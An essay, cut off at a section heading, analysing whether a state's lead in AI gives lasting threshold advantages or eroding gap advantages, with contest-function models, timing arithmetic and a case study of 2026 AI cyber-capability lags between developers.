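# Absolute Capability Thresholds and Relative Gaps as Sources of AI Advantage

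## The question and the terms it needs

A state that leads its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) can gain from the lead in two ways, which differ in what happens when a rival catches up. Suppose that in March the leading state uses AI to find and destroy its rival's nuclear missiles. If the rival has an equally good AI in September, the missiles are still gone. Suppose instead that the leading state only uses its AI to design better drones. In September the rival's AI can design equally good drones, and the leader's advantage ends once the rival has built them. The rival's AI is six months behind in both cases, but in the first the leader used that time to do something that the rival's later progress does not undo.

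How much a lead of a few months matters depends on this distinction. A state that arrives second may be too late if the important gains resemble the destroyed missiles, but if they resemble the drones, it is at a disadvantage for half a year and then recovers.

### Thresholds, gaps and lags

A threshold advantage comes from being first to reach a level of capability at which some decisive action becomes possible. Being far more capable than that may add little. A gap advantage depends on how far the leader is ahead of the rival, and it shrinks as the rival catches up. The lag is the calendar time between when the leader reaches a capability level and when the rival does.

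A threshold is absolute only in a limited sense. An AI that can break into a military network can beat that network's current defences, but the defender can raise the threshold by improving them. The advantage is still a threshold advantage because the leader needs to reach the threshold only once, before the rival can respond, and does not need to stay ahead afterwards.

People use "lead" for both the lag, which is the length of time by which the rival trails, and the gap, which is the difference in what the two sides can do at one moment. In a simple case, the useful work that a state gets from its AI doubles every *d* months, and its rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The rival then always has a fraction 2^(−*L*/*d*) of the leader's capacity. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of twelve, that is about 71 percent. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same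 lag leaves the rival with 25 percent, and at one month with less than 2 percent. AI capability has no single unit, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how an unchanged lag can become a much larger gap when progress speeds up. For a threshold advantage, the lag matters directly, because a six-month lag means that only one side has the capability for six months, whatever the size of the gap.

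The lag also depends on how the rival catches up. It can train its own model independently, steal another developer's model weights, or use distillation. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model, so theft could cut the lag to almost nothing. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets the rival imitate the stronger model without access to its weights.

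Even a perfect copy of a model needs chips to run on, so two states with the same model can get very different amounts of work from it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes a measure of this called National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. A rival may therefore match the quality of the leader's best model and still produce less output. Quality may be most of what matters for breaking into one well-defended network, but quantity matters at least as much for running a million automated engineers.

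### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest advantage discussed in this field is a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014. An actor has a DSA when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition Mateusz quotes in an analysis written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis.

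The definition is relative to what opponents have. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The entry also treats domination as a much harder standard than the ability to destroy, since domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. A state that could defeat everyone this spring, but would be vulnerable again once a rival caught up in the autumn, would not meet that condition unless it used its lead to stop the rival from catching up.

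Nuclear weapons are the main reason the standard is so high. A state that wants to dominate a nuclear-armed rival needs some way to counter the rival's second-strike forces, which are nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker has to find them first. The state could use counterforce, which means attacking the rival's nuclear forces rather than its cities. It could also use missile defence, or disable the people and computers that control the forces. Otherwise the rival can still inflict enormous destruction, however far behind it is in everything else.

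DSA describes what an advantage is sufficient to achieve, not how the leader gained it or how long the leader must stay ahead to keep it. A state could in principle reach DSA by crossing one threshold, such as developing a reliable way to disarm every rival, or by opening a gap so wide that rivals could not resist in any field. Most advantages fall well short of DSA. Mateusz gives two examples. A state might be sure to win a war eventually but only with sizeable losses, or it might have the strongest negotiating position and still have to compromise.

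Mateusz doubts that even very great superiority would amount to a DSA. He points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to get the political outcome it fought for against much weaker opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off every attempt at contact with Stone Age technology. These cases are better evidence about ruling people than about disarming them. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the American difficulty was mostly in building and keeping a friendly government. A leader that only wanted to remove a rival's missiles would have a narrower task, and could succeed without being able to govern any of the rival's territory. North Sentinel is weaker evidence still, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no modern state has much reason to want control of the island's people. So an advantage can be a lasting threshold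 advantage and still fall far short of world domination.

### Claims that mix the two

Much of the public argument about an AI race does not distinguish thresholds from gaps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in an influential 2024 essay that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever led in it a decisive economic and military advantage. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with military technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. That example shows a gap, because the coalition's advantage lay in having better sensors, munitions and tank sights than Iraq, and an Iraqi army with the same equipment would have been much harder to defeat. The essay also predicts that superintelligence could find the quietest submarines and destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use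 it. That capability would be a threshold, and the Gulf War does little to support the prediction because Iraq had no nuclear deterrent.

The two arguments imply different strategies for the leader. If the Gulf War is the right comparison, the leader has to hold its lead for as long as it expects to need it, and a rival that closes the gap before any fighting starts has lost very little. If the right comparison is instead disarming the rival, the leader gains nothing lasting from the capability unless it acts, or successfully threatens to act, before the rival catches up. Aschenbrenner allows that a lead of only months might be decisive in a very fast takeoff. That could be because a few months might open an enormous gap, or because they might be enough to carry out a single irreversible operation.

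Other wordings cause the same problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. Mateusz treats this phrase as equivalent in substance to Aschenbrenner's and Bostrom's. That may be reasonable when deciding whether to join a race, since all three are about using AI to shape the world's future, but they differ on timing. Superiority is relative and ends when the weaker force catches up, whereas a state with a DSA in the strict sense could stop the other from catching up at all.

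Pruet and colleagues, whose paper draws on interviews with senior national security figures, name both ideas in a list of the features of AI most likely to affect international security. The list includes "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" and the routes of diffusion that govern how fast advantages erode. Fast erosion hurts a leader only if its advantage is a relative gap, or if it has not yet acted on a threshold. Once it has acted, the later spread of the technology may change little.

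The paper then contrasts two limiting cases. In one, AI capabilities improve gradually as developers put in more resources. In the other, they improve abruptly, and the fear that a small lead will be decisive comes from this second case. The first case corresponds only loosely to relative gaps and the second to absolute thresholds, because gradual improvement can also cross a threshold. For example, a submarine detector that gets better by a few percent a year may still pass the point at which no submarine can hide, and the military consequence would be abrupt.

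An abrupt gain can also be a gap advantage. Pruet and colleagues give a good example, though they don't describe it in those terms. They consider the depth of machine planning, meaning how many successive decisions ahead an AI can reliably work out the consequences. Some operations contain traps, in which a move looks attractive but turns out badly later. If a trap becomes visible only at the twelfth decision, a state whose AI plans fifteen decisions ahead can set it for a rival whose AI plans ten. The leader gains this option abruptly when its AI can plan deep enough to see the trap, and loses it just as abruptly when the rival's AI can do the same. After that, the leader keeps no advantage from the trap unless the rival has already lost something it cannot replace.

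Pruet and colleagues observe that leading models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time. They infer that, if this pattern holds, the developer that crosses one threshold first will cross many first. A leader would then hold several options during the same few months. The paper also describes an intermediate case of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in narrow areas such as cyber security. A state could then be first in one field and behind in another, so it would be misleading to speak of a single national lag.

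### How far AI goes and how easily rivals follow

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more orderly way to set out the disagreement. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay in January 2026, and the website Kritik Bakış reprinted it the following month. Two of its questions matter most here. How far will AI progress go: towards superintelligence that can improve itself, or to a plateau of systems that are impressive in some areas and poor in others? And how easy is it to catch up with a breakthrough? (The essay has a third, whether China is really racing for the frontier, and the three together produce eight possible worlds.)

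On the first question, Sullivan and Feldman think that even a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence. If progress levels off, they see a weaker case for unlimited spending at the frontier and a stronger one for putting existing AI to use. On the second, they say that espionage, stolen weights, distillation and clever training on older hardware make catching up easier, while dependence on advanced chips, specialist knowledge, unusual datasets and a deep pool of talent makes it harder. Governments can shift the balance to some extent, for instance with export controls on chips.

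Sullivan estimates that the US now leads China by about six months, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on one index.

The two questions help, but they do not settle whether a late rival cancels the leader's gains. The hardest combination is that superintelligence is possible and easy to copy. Sullivan and Feldman expect the leader's advantage to be short-lived in that case, but warn that letting someone else get there first, even briefly, would leave the United States vulnerable. They also suggest that Washington might use a short period as the sole leader to block others from catching up, or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences. Both claims can be true,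 because whether a short lead is harmless depends on what the leader can finish in that time and whether the rival can undo it.

A levelling-off of AI progress does not remove the problem either. A system that is excellent at coding but mediocre at judgement would count as bounded in Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, yet it might still be the first able to get through a rival's cyber defences. They are probably right that a plateau lowers the value of being first for most uses of AI. The exceptions are actions that need only a narrow skill, and a general forecast about superintelligence will not identify them. Finding them requires asking, for each action, how long it takes, how soon the rival could counter it, and what would be left to recover afterwards.

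## A test for telling thresholds from gaps

A rival that catches up a few months later is too late only if the leader's action meets three conditions. The action's success must have depended on reaching some level of capability, not on staying far ahead. The leader must have finished the action before the rival could counter it. And the result must last once the rival has equally good AI. An action can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, an attack may need only a small lead in AI but take so long to prepare that the rival catches up first.

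### How the payoff depends on the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask whether the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a DSA. By AGI they mean AI that can pursue complex goals on its own and is at least as good as the best humans at every kind of intellectual work. They divide AI progress into capability levels. People who want their country to race, they think, seem to assume that at some level N a state dominates any rival with weaker AI, even one at level N − 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this far from obvious. If progress is fairly continuous, a one-level lead may never be enough, and a state might need AI at level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15.

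If one level is enough, a lead of a few months may be sufficient, but if it takes fifteen levels, the leader has to get far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that to be hard because the rival can steal model weights, distil the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputes a similar view, that no project gains a DSA when progress is gradual because other projects are always only slightly less powerful.

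The contrast between levels is useful, but it leaves open whether the difference or the ratio between them matters. A state at level 30 whose rival is at level 15 is fifteen levels ahead and at twice the rival's level. Suppose the leader climbs to level 60 and the rival to level 45. If the difference matters, the rival is as badly off as before, but if the ratio matters, it is much safer.

The other problem is that both versions compare one side's AI with the other's. A state that needs to be only one level ahead still has a gap advantage, though it loses that advantage as soon as the rival climbs one level. A threshold advantage depends on whether the leader's AI can beat the rival's current defences.

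Economists describe payoffs of this sort with a contest success function, a formula that turns what each side brings to a contest into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families of them. If the leader brings *x* and the rival brings *y*, the leader's chance of winning in the ratio form is

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

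and in the difference form it is

1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*y* − *x*))).

The numbers *m* and *k* set how strongly the outcome responds to a lead. In both forms, two equal sides each have a 50 percent chance of winning. The odds in the ratio form stay the same if both sides double their strength, while the odds in the difference form stay the same if both add an equal amount (Jia and Skaperdas, *Technologies of Conflict*, 2011). Hirshleifer had resources such as troops and effort in mind, so applying the formulas to AI capability extends his idea.

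Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit fighting under nearly ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. The difference form suits fighting in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A side that brings nothing to the contest loses everything in the ratio form but keeps a small chance of winning in the difference form, about 2 percent if *k* is 0.04 and the opponent's strength is 100. A state with a few missile submarines that nobody can find is closer to the difference form, however weak its other forces are.

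A step function, unlike either formula, describes an attack that fails completely below some level of capability and works reliably above it. The leader succeeds if its capability exceeds the strength of the rival's defence, *D*, and fails otherwise. The rival's AI capability, *y*, does not appear in the function, although it may affect *D*.

The table applies all three functions to the same invented leads, with *m* = 3, *k* = 0.04 and *D* = 105. The last three columns give the leader's chance of success.

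| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio form | Difference form | Step function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 89% | 88% | 0% |
| 110 | 50 | 91% | 92% | 100% |
| 110 | 100 | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 110 | 109 | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| 1,010 | 1,000 | 51% | 60% | 100% |

When the leader improves from 100 to 110 against a rival at 50, its chance of success rises by only a few points in the ratio and difference forms, but from zero to 100 per cent in the step function. If the rival then improves from 50 to 109 while the defence stays at 105, the leader loses nearly all its advantage in the ratio and difference forms but none in the step function. This suggests testing a real case by asking whether, with the rival's defences held fixed, the leader's prospects depend only on its own progress or also on how good the rival's AI is.

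A large *m* makes the ratio form look much more like a step. With a 10 percent lead, the leader wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 3, 72 percent if it is 10, and 99 percent if it is 50. With only a 1 percent lead, the leader wins 99 percent of the time if *m* is 500. So a large enough *m* makes any lead decisive. Hirshleifer notes that the classic equations of combat, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War, amount to the extreme case, where the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

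But the step then comes at the point where the two sides are equal, because the leader wins by being ahead of the rival, not by getting past a defence. If the rival draws level, the odds return to 50 percent however large *m* is, and if the rival moves 1 percent ahead, it wins almost every time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of algorithmic trading, where a very slightly faster firm can profit from tiny market inefficiencies. It can do so only until a competitor becomes faster. A small lead can therefore be decisive and still be a gap advantage.

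Some gaps give the leader very little advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which a better program was hardly more useful. Followers can catch up with a leader that has reached such a ceiling, but the leader may still have gained from getting there first, depending on what it did in the meantime.

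Two models of technology races use the difference form, and both are easy to overinterpret. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses "decisiveness" to mean how steeply the chance of winning rises with the performance gap. In a completely decisive race, the state with the higher performance is certain to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the leader's chance of winning as 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/σ)), where σ is technological uncertainty. With a gap of 0.1, the leader wins 73 percent of the time if σ is 0.1, and almost always if σ is 0.01.

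In both models, however, winning means getting the technology first, and the modellers choose separately how much the loser suffers. A tiny lead could therefore make winning the race nearly certain even if the technology gave the winner only a modest advantage. This means the models are no evidence that a small lead in AI would be decisive in a war.

It is also unclear which function best describes real fighting. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) found no consensus and compared the ratio and difference forms on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century wars. For the Second World War, the main collection of battle data records only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so researchers cannot use those battles to estimate the difference form, which requires each side's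 combat power.

For AI, the choice between the two forms is partly a choice of units. Jia and Skaperdas note that the forms are the same up to a logarithm. If *x* and *y* in the difference form are the logarithms of two capabilities, then exp(*k*(*y* − *x*)) is the ratio of the rival's capability to the leader's, raised to the power *k*. AI capability has no natural unit, so the same advantage is a ratio if an analyst measures capability by computing power and a difference if the analyst uses the logarithm of computing power. The step function avoids this problem because stretching or squeezing the scale cannot change whether the leader's capability exceeds the rival's defence, as long as both are on the same scale.

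Military history gives some reason to doubt that technology usually has a very steep effect. Jia and Skaperdas summarise Rotte and Schmidt's study of battles since 1600. Surprise, larger numbers, and good leadership, morale, intelligence and logistics all helped the attacker to win, but better technology had no clear effect. This finding calls for caution because most of the battles lasted a day at most, and the historians who scored each side's morale and leadership already knew who had won. It is weak evidence about a technological lead as wide as the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, and weaker still about an attack that no army has attempted.

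Jia and Skaperdas also describe a version that fits the example of levels 30 and 15 better than the basic forms do. In it, a side wins only if it outperforms the other by more than some minimum, and anything less produces a draw. If the minimum is around fifteen levels, a state that is five levels ahead will probably only draw. An advantage that depends on a gap can therefore also depend on a threshold, which is how large the gap must be. The rival can cancel such an advantage without catching up completely, by getting close enough to force a draw.

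### Why most thresholds move

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an AI model's performance, which is measured directly by metrics such as error rate, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance improves continuously, while a capability may appear abruptly. In their hypothetical example, the largest investor in computing power gets Capability X first and may have a monopoly on it for a while. As training becomes cheaper, smaller companies and eventually individuals can reach it too. One of their real examples is adding three-digit numbers, which language models became much better at after only a small increase in investment.

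Most of the thresholds that people describe as absolute can move, because a rival can make the task harder. It can make its network harder to break into, make its submarines quieter so that finding them takes a better sensor, or build more missiles so that an attacker has to destroy more of them. Nobody can make three-digit addition harder, so that threshold is fixed.

The defender's advantage can be large. Jia and Skaperdas represent it by giving each side a weight in the ratio form. If, for illustration, the defender's weight is eight times the attacker's and *m* is still 3, the attacker needs twice the defender's capability for an even chance. A leader with a capability of 110 attacking a defender with 100 would win only 14 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent without the weights.

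In the step function, the rival can raise *D*. Suppose the leader is at 110, the rival at 100, and the rival's defence at 105. A few months later, the leader has reached 115 and the rival 105, and the rival has used its better AI to strengthen its defence to 120. The leader is still ten points ahead, but it can no longer overcome the rival's defence, as it could have earlier.

The leader's defences can also improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers of the most advanced models could use those models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. By the time the rival's AI could have broken into the leader's networks as they were a few months earlier, the leader may have fixed the vulnerabilities. Two states that reach the same level of AI at different times may therefore not get the same options from it.

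Defence does not always keep up. Pilz and colleagues give an example from biotechnology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. A few thresholds cannot move at all. If the leader has recorded a rival's encrypted messages, the rival can switch to a better cipher, but that won't make the recorded messages any harder to read. The leader can take its time with these fixed thresholds, but in most other cases it has to act before the rival raises the threshold.

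### Whether the leader can act in time

The window is the period in which the leader can act before any effective countermeasure is in place. It opens when the leader's AI reaches the necessary level and closes in one of two ways, whichever happens first. The rival may reach the same level and use its AI to build a countermeasure, which takes the lag plus the response time (the time the rival needs to field a countermeasure once it has the same capability). Or the rival may find a countermeasure that does not need equally good AI, such as disconnecting a network or moving its missiles around.

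Before the window closes, the leader has to turn its AI into something it can use and then use it. The conversion time is the time needed to turn a capability in a model into a working operation, weapon or industry. The operation time is how long the action itself takes. The leader can act in time if

conversion time + operation time < window,

where the window is the smaller of

- lag + response time, and
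- the time until the rival has a countermeasure that needs no equal AI.

The table shows an invented example, with all figures in months. A state wants to use its AI to design and build weapons for a strike that would take one month. The rival's AI is six months behind, and the rival has no countermeasure that works without equal AI.

| Case | Conversion | Operation | Lag | Response | Leader needs | Window | Result |
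|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 60 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 61 | 18 | Fails |
| AI speeds the leader's conversion tenfold | 6 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 18 | Succeeds |
| AI also speeds the rival's response tenfold | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 7 | 7.2 | Barely succeeds |

Without any speed-up, a six-month lead would not help with this strike. The leader's weapons would be ready more than three years after the rival had countered them. The strike could succeed only if the rival lagged by more than 49 months.

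If AI speeds up only the leader's conversion, the strike is feasible with 11 months to spare. It would be feasible even if the rival stole the model weights on the first day, cutting the lag to zero, because the rival would still need 12 months to respond. A rival with an equally good model can remain vulnerable for some time because it has not yet built anything with it.

If AI speeds up the rival's response as well, the lag accounts for almost the whole window. The leader has 0.2 months to spare, or about six days, and would fail if the lag were five and a half months instead of six. If its weights were stolen, its window would shrink to little more than a month. A government seems very unlikely to start a major war if it expects to finish only six days before the enemy is ready, especially when it can only estimate the rival's lag and response time.

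Speeding up both sides equally helps the leader more here. If AI speeds up both the leader's conversion and the rival's response fivefold, the leader needs 13 months but has only 8.4, so it fails. At twentyfold, it needs 4 months and has 6.6. It begins to succeed at a speed-up of 9.6 times. The leader benefits because its task was longer to begin with, and because the six-month lag stays the same while everything else except the operation gets shorter. This benefit could disappear if faster progress also helped the rival catch up sooner. With a tenfold speed-up and a lag of 0.6 months, the window would be 1.8 months, far too short for the leader.

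How much AI can shorten conversion depends on what the state is making, and software is very different from heavy weapons. But the arithmetic already shows that a forecast of rapid AI progress is not enough to determine whether a lead is decisive, because that also depends on which steps speed up and for whom.

A rival's lag in AI can be irrelevant if the rival has a countermeasure that doesn't require equally capable AI. Suppose the rival could protect its forces within five months by hiding them better. The leader would then fail even if it cut its conversion time to six months and the rival's AI were ten years behind. People thinking about an AI race can easily overlook this because they naturally assume that the rival has to respond with AI of its own.

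Either side may also start early. The leader can build launchers or gain access to a network before its model is ready, in which case only the remaining work counts towards the conversion time. The rival can prepare too, if it sees what the leader is working on. Secrecy delays the rival's preparation, while a public release of the model can speed it up by showing the rival what it needs to defend against.

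The same sum helps explain why long campaigns usually depend on a gap. Suppose the leader wants to fight a two-year war with better drones, and its conversion time is six months. It needs 30 months in total, but a rival with a lag of six months and a response time of 12 can field a countermeasure after 18. The leader can still win if it keeps improving its drones faster than the rival can counter them, but it then has to stay ahead throughout the war, which it wouldn't have to do for a strike that is over in a month.

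### Whether the effect lasts

An action that fits into the window may still change very little. If a cyberattack shuts down a rival's air defences for a week and nothing else happens during that week, the rival has lost almost nothing once it restarts them. The action's importance depends on how the rival's position after it has caught up compares with the position it would have been in if the leader had never acted.

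Some definitions make permanence part of what a DSA is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, requires that the leader can sustain its position indefinitely. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it means that anyone claiming a state has a DSA must show both that its AI is better and that the rival could not recover.

The disagreement about whether leads last is often very general. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, past a certain point, a leader could maintain or even increase its lead indefinitely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that a temporary speed advantage turns into a permanent strategic position. A temporary advantage may become permanent through some actions, such as destroying a rival's missiles, but not through others, such as designing better drones.

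Models of AI races often leave this out. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the race stops when one state develops superintelligence, and the loser gets a fixed payoff. They acknowledge this as a limitation, since in reality the loser might still develop its own. Because they set the size of the winner's advantage themselves, the model cannot show whether a state that develops superintelligence six months after the winner has lost anything permanently.

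A lasting gain does not prove that the leader had a threshold advantage. The trading firm keeps the money it made while it was the fastest, even after its competitors catch up. It still had a gap advantage, because the extra income stopped once the others were as fast. An economic lead can likewise leave a state richer without letting it take any single action that its rival was too late to prevent.

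A successful strike also doesn't guarantee a permanent gain, because the rival may be able to rebuild. Suppose the rival needs 36 months to replace the missiles it lost, or 3.6 months if AI speeds up construction tenfold. To keep the rival disarmed, the leader has to be able to strike again before the new missiles are ready, or stop the rival from building them. A second strike has to fit into its own window, against a rival that now has equally good AI and knows what to expect.

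## Being first to defeat a rival's cyber defences

Breaking into a rival's computers is probably the fastest way to turn AI capability into military advantage. A model that can write attack software produces the weapon directly, without a factory. But the leader's advantage also fades quickly, because the rival can repair its software and remove intruders.

### How flaws become access

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an outsider can use to make it misbehave, and an exploit is a way of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's makers do not yet know about. An attacker needs both the skill to find a flaw and the separate skill to build an exploit for it. One flaw is rarely enough against well-defended software. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a serious flaw in the Firefox browser usually gives an attacker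 control of only a walled-off part of it, so real attackers generally have to chain several exploits.

The first state to have an AI with both skills can build up a stock of zero-days in the software its rival uses. It can use some of them to gain access, meaning a hidden presence in the rival's networks, and save the rest. The stock shrinks whenever someone else finds one of the flaws and the software's maker fixes it. Access can outlast the flaw that provided it, because fixing the flaw does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Access ends when the rival discovers the intruder or replaces the machines.

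A stock of flaws loses its value faster than the individual flaws are fixed, because a chain fails when any one of its flaws is fixed. Suppose other people find and fix 5 percent of the flaws each month, and each flaw survives independently of the others. After six months, 74 percent of the flaws still work, but a chain of four has only a 29 percent chance of working. At 20 percent a month, 26 percent of the flaws survive and the chain's chance is below 1 percent. The leader can compensate by preparing more chains than it needs. With 100 separate chains into the same network, it could expect about 29 to work after six months at the lower rate, but probably none at the higher one.

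The rate is likely to rise as more people search with good AI. Mozilla's staff reported on Attack & Defense, a blog about Firefox security, that duplicate reports of flaws had increased. Outside researchers and Mozilla's own tools were sometimes finding the same flaw at about the same time, so Mozilla now reserves seven days for its tools before it will pay anyone else. A secret stock of flaws loses value sooner when many people find the same ones, although the duplicates may mostly be the easier flaws.

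Conversion is fast by comparison. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping China behind in AI, predicts that a government could field a new capability for finding vulnerabilities within "weeks, not years". That is plausible for writing exploits. Getting into a particular network and learning enough about it to do damage at a chosen moment may take much longer, but that counts as operation time.

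### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Their team at Anthropic had identified thousands of serious flaws in about a month. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand searches that found it also produced several dozen other findings, and cost less than $20,000 in total.

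AI models' ability to write exploits improved abruptly. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, turned a set of flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer can therefore cross a threshold in cyber capability without aiming for it, and its government may learn of the new option only after the model is tested.

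How much better the model was at finding flaws is less certain. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, far fewer than Mythos Preview found. But the count depends on how much is spent on the search. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos is any better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

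Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in building exploits and an uncertain one in finding flaws, which is consistent with much of Schneier's criticism. The distinction matters for a rival that is behind, because an attacker needs exploits, whereas a defender can repair a flaw without building one. If older models can find most of the flaws, the rival can start repairing its systems before it has a model equal to the leader's.

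### How long rivals took to catch up

Early reports differed on how far OpenAI was behind Anthropic. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written in April for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein cited a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising a similar model.

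The best common test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table combines that result with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is AISI's American counterpart, and Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

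| Model | Developer | Announced | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Anthropic | April 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 1 |

On this test OpenAI equalled the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks. The delay was longer on other tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that the later version, which Anthropic's partners received, was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. That would put OpenAI about four months behind, but the estimates are rough, with 90 percent ranges of three to thirteen months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks many people saw the two models as equals because they looked at results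 for the early version, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the model's single full completion makes the Chinese company look closer to the American developers than it was. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI had measured an average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so by that measure Moonshot was about five months behind. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

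So a late developer can be near one threshold and far from another. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely downloadable models have already closed the gap enough to be very useful for attacks. This is probably true of small, badly protected networks, the kind The Last Ones imitates. In July it was not yet true of software as well defended as a modern browser.

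AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best downloadable models perform on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a developer four to seven months behind can complete tasks 36 to 55 percent as long as the leader's.

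Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, six and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, having removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article in The Next Web, reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. One test score is not enough to rank the model against Mythos Preview, but it suggests that much of the weakness visible in July had gone by the autumn.

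AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability because it planned to let anyone download it, at a time of growing fear about AI-assisted hacking. For a contest between states, though, the 90.5 percent figure may be more relevant, because a government that could obtain the unfiltered version, or get the company to train another, would not be limited to what the public can download. Counting from 7 April also makes the lag look shorter than it was, because Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month before it told anyone.

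Google's date is harder to determine. UK AISI and CAISI say that four publicly available closed models, which they don't name, had completed The Last Ones by the summer. By October, security researchers had used both Google's and OpenAI's models to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The lags in this episode therefore ranged from a few weeks to about half a year, depending on the developer and the test.

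### Repairs and the race to exploit

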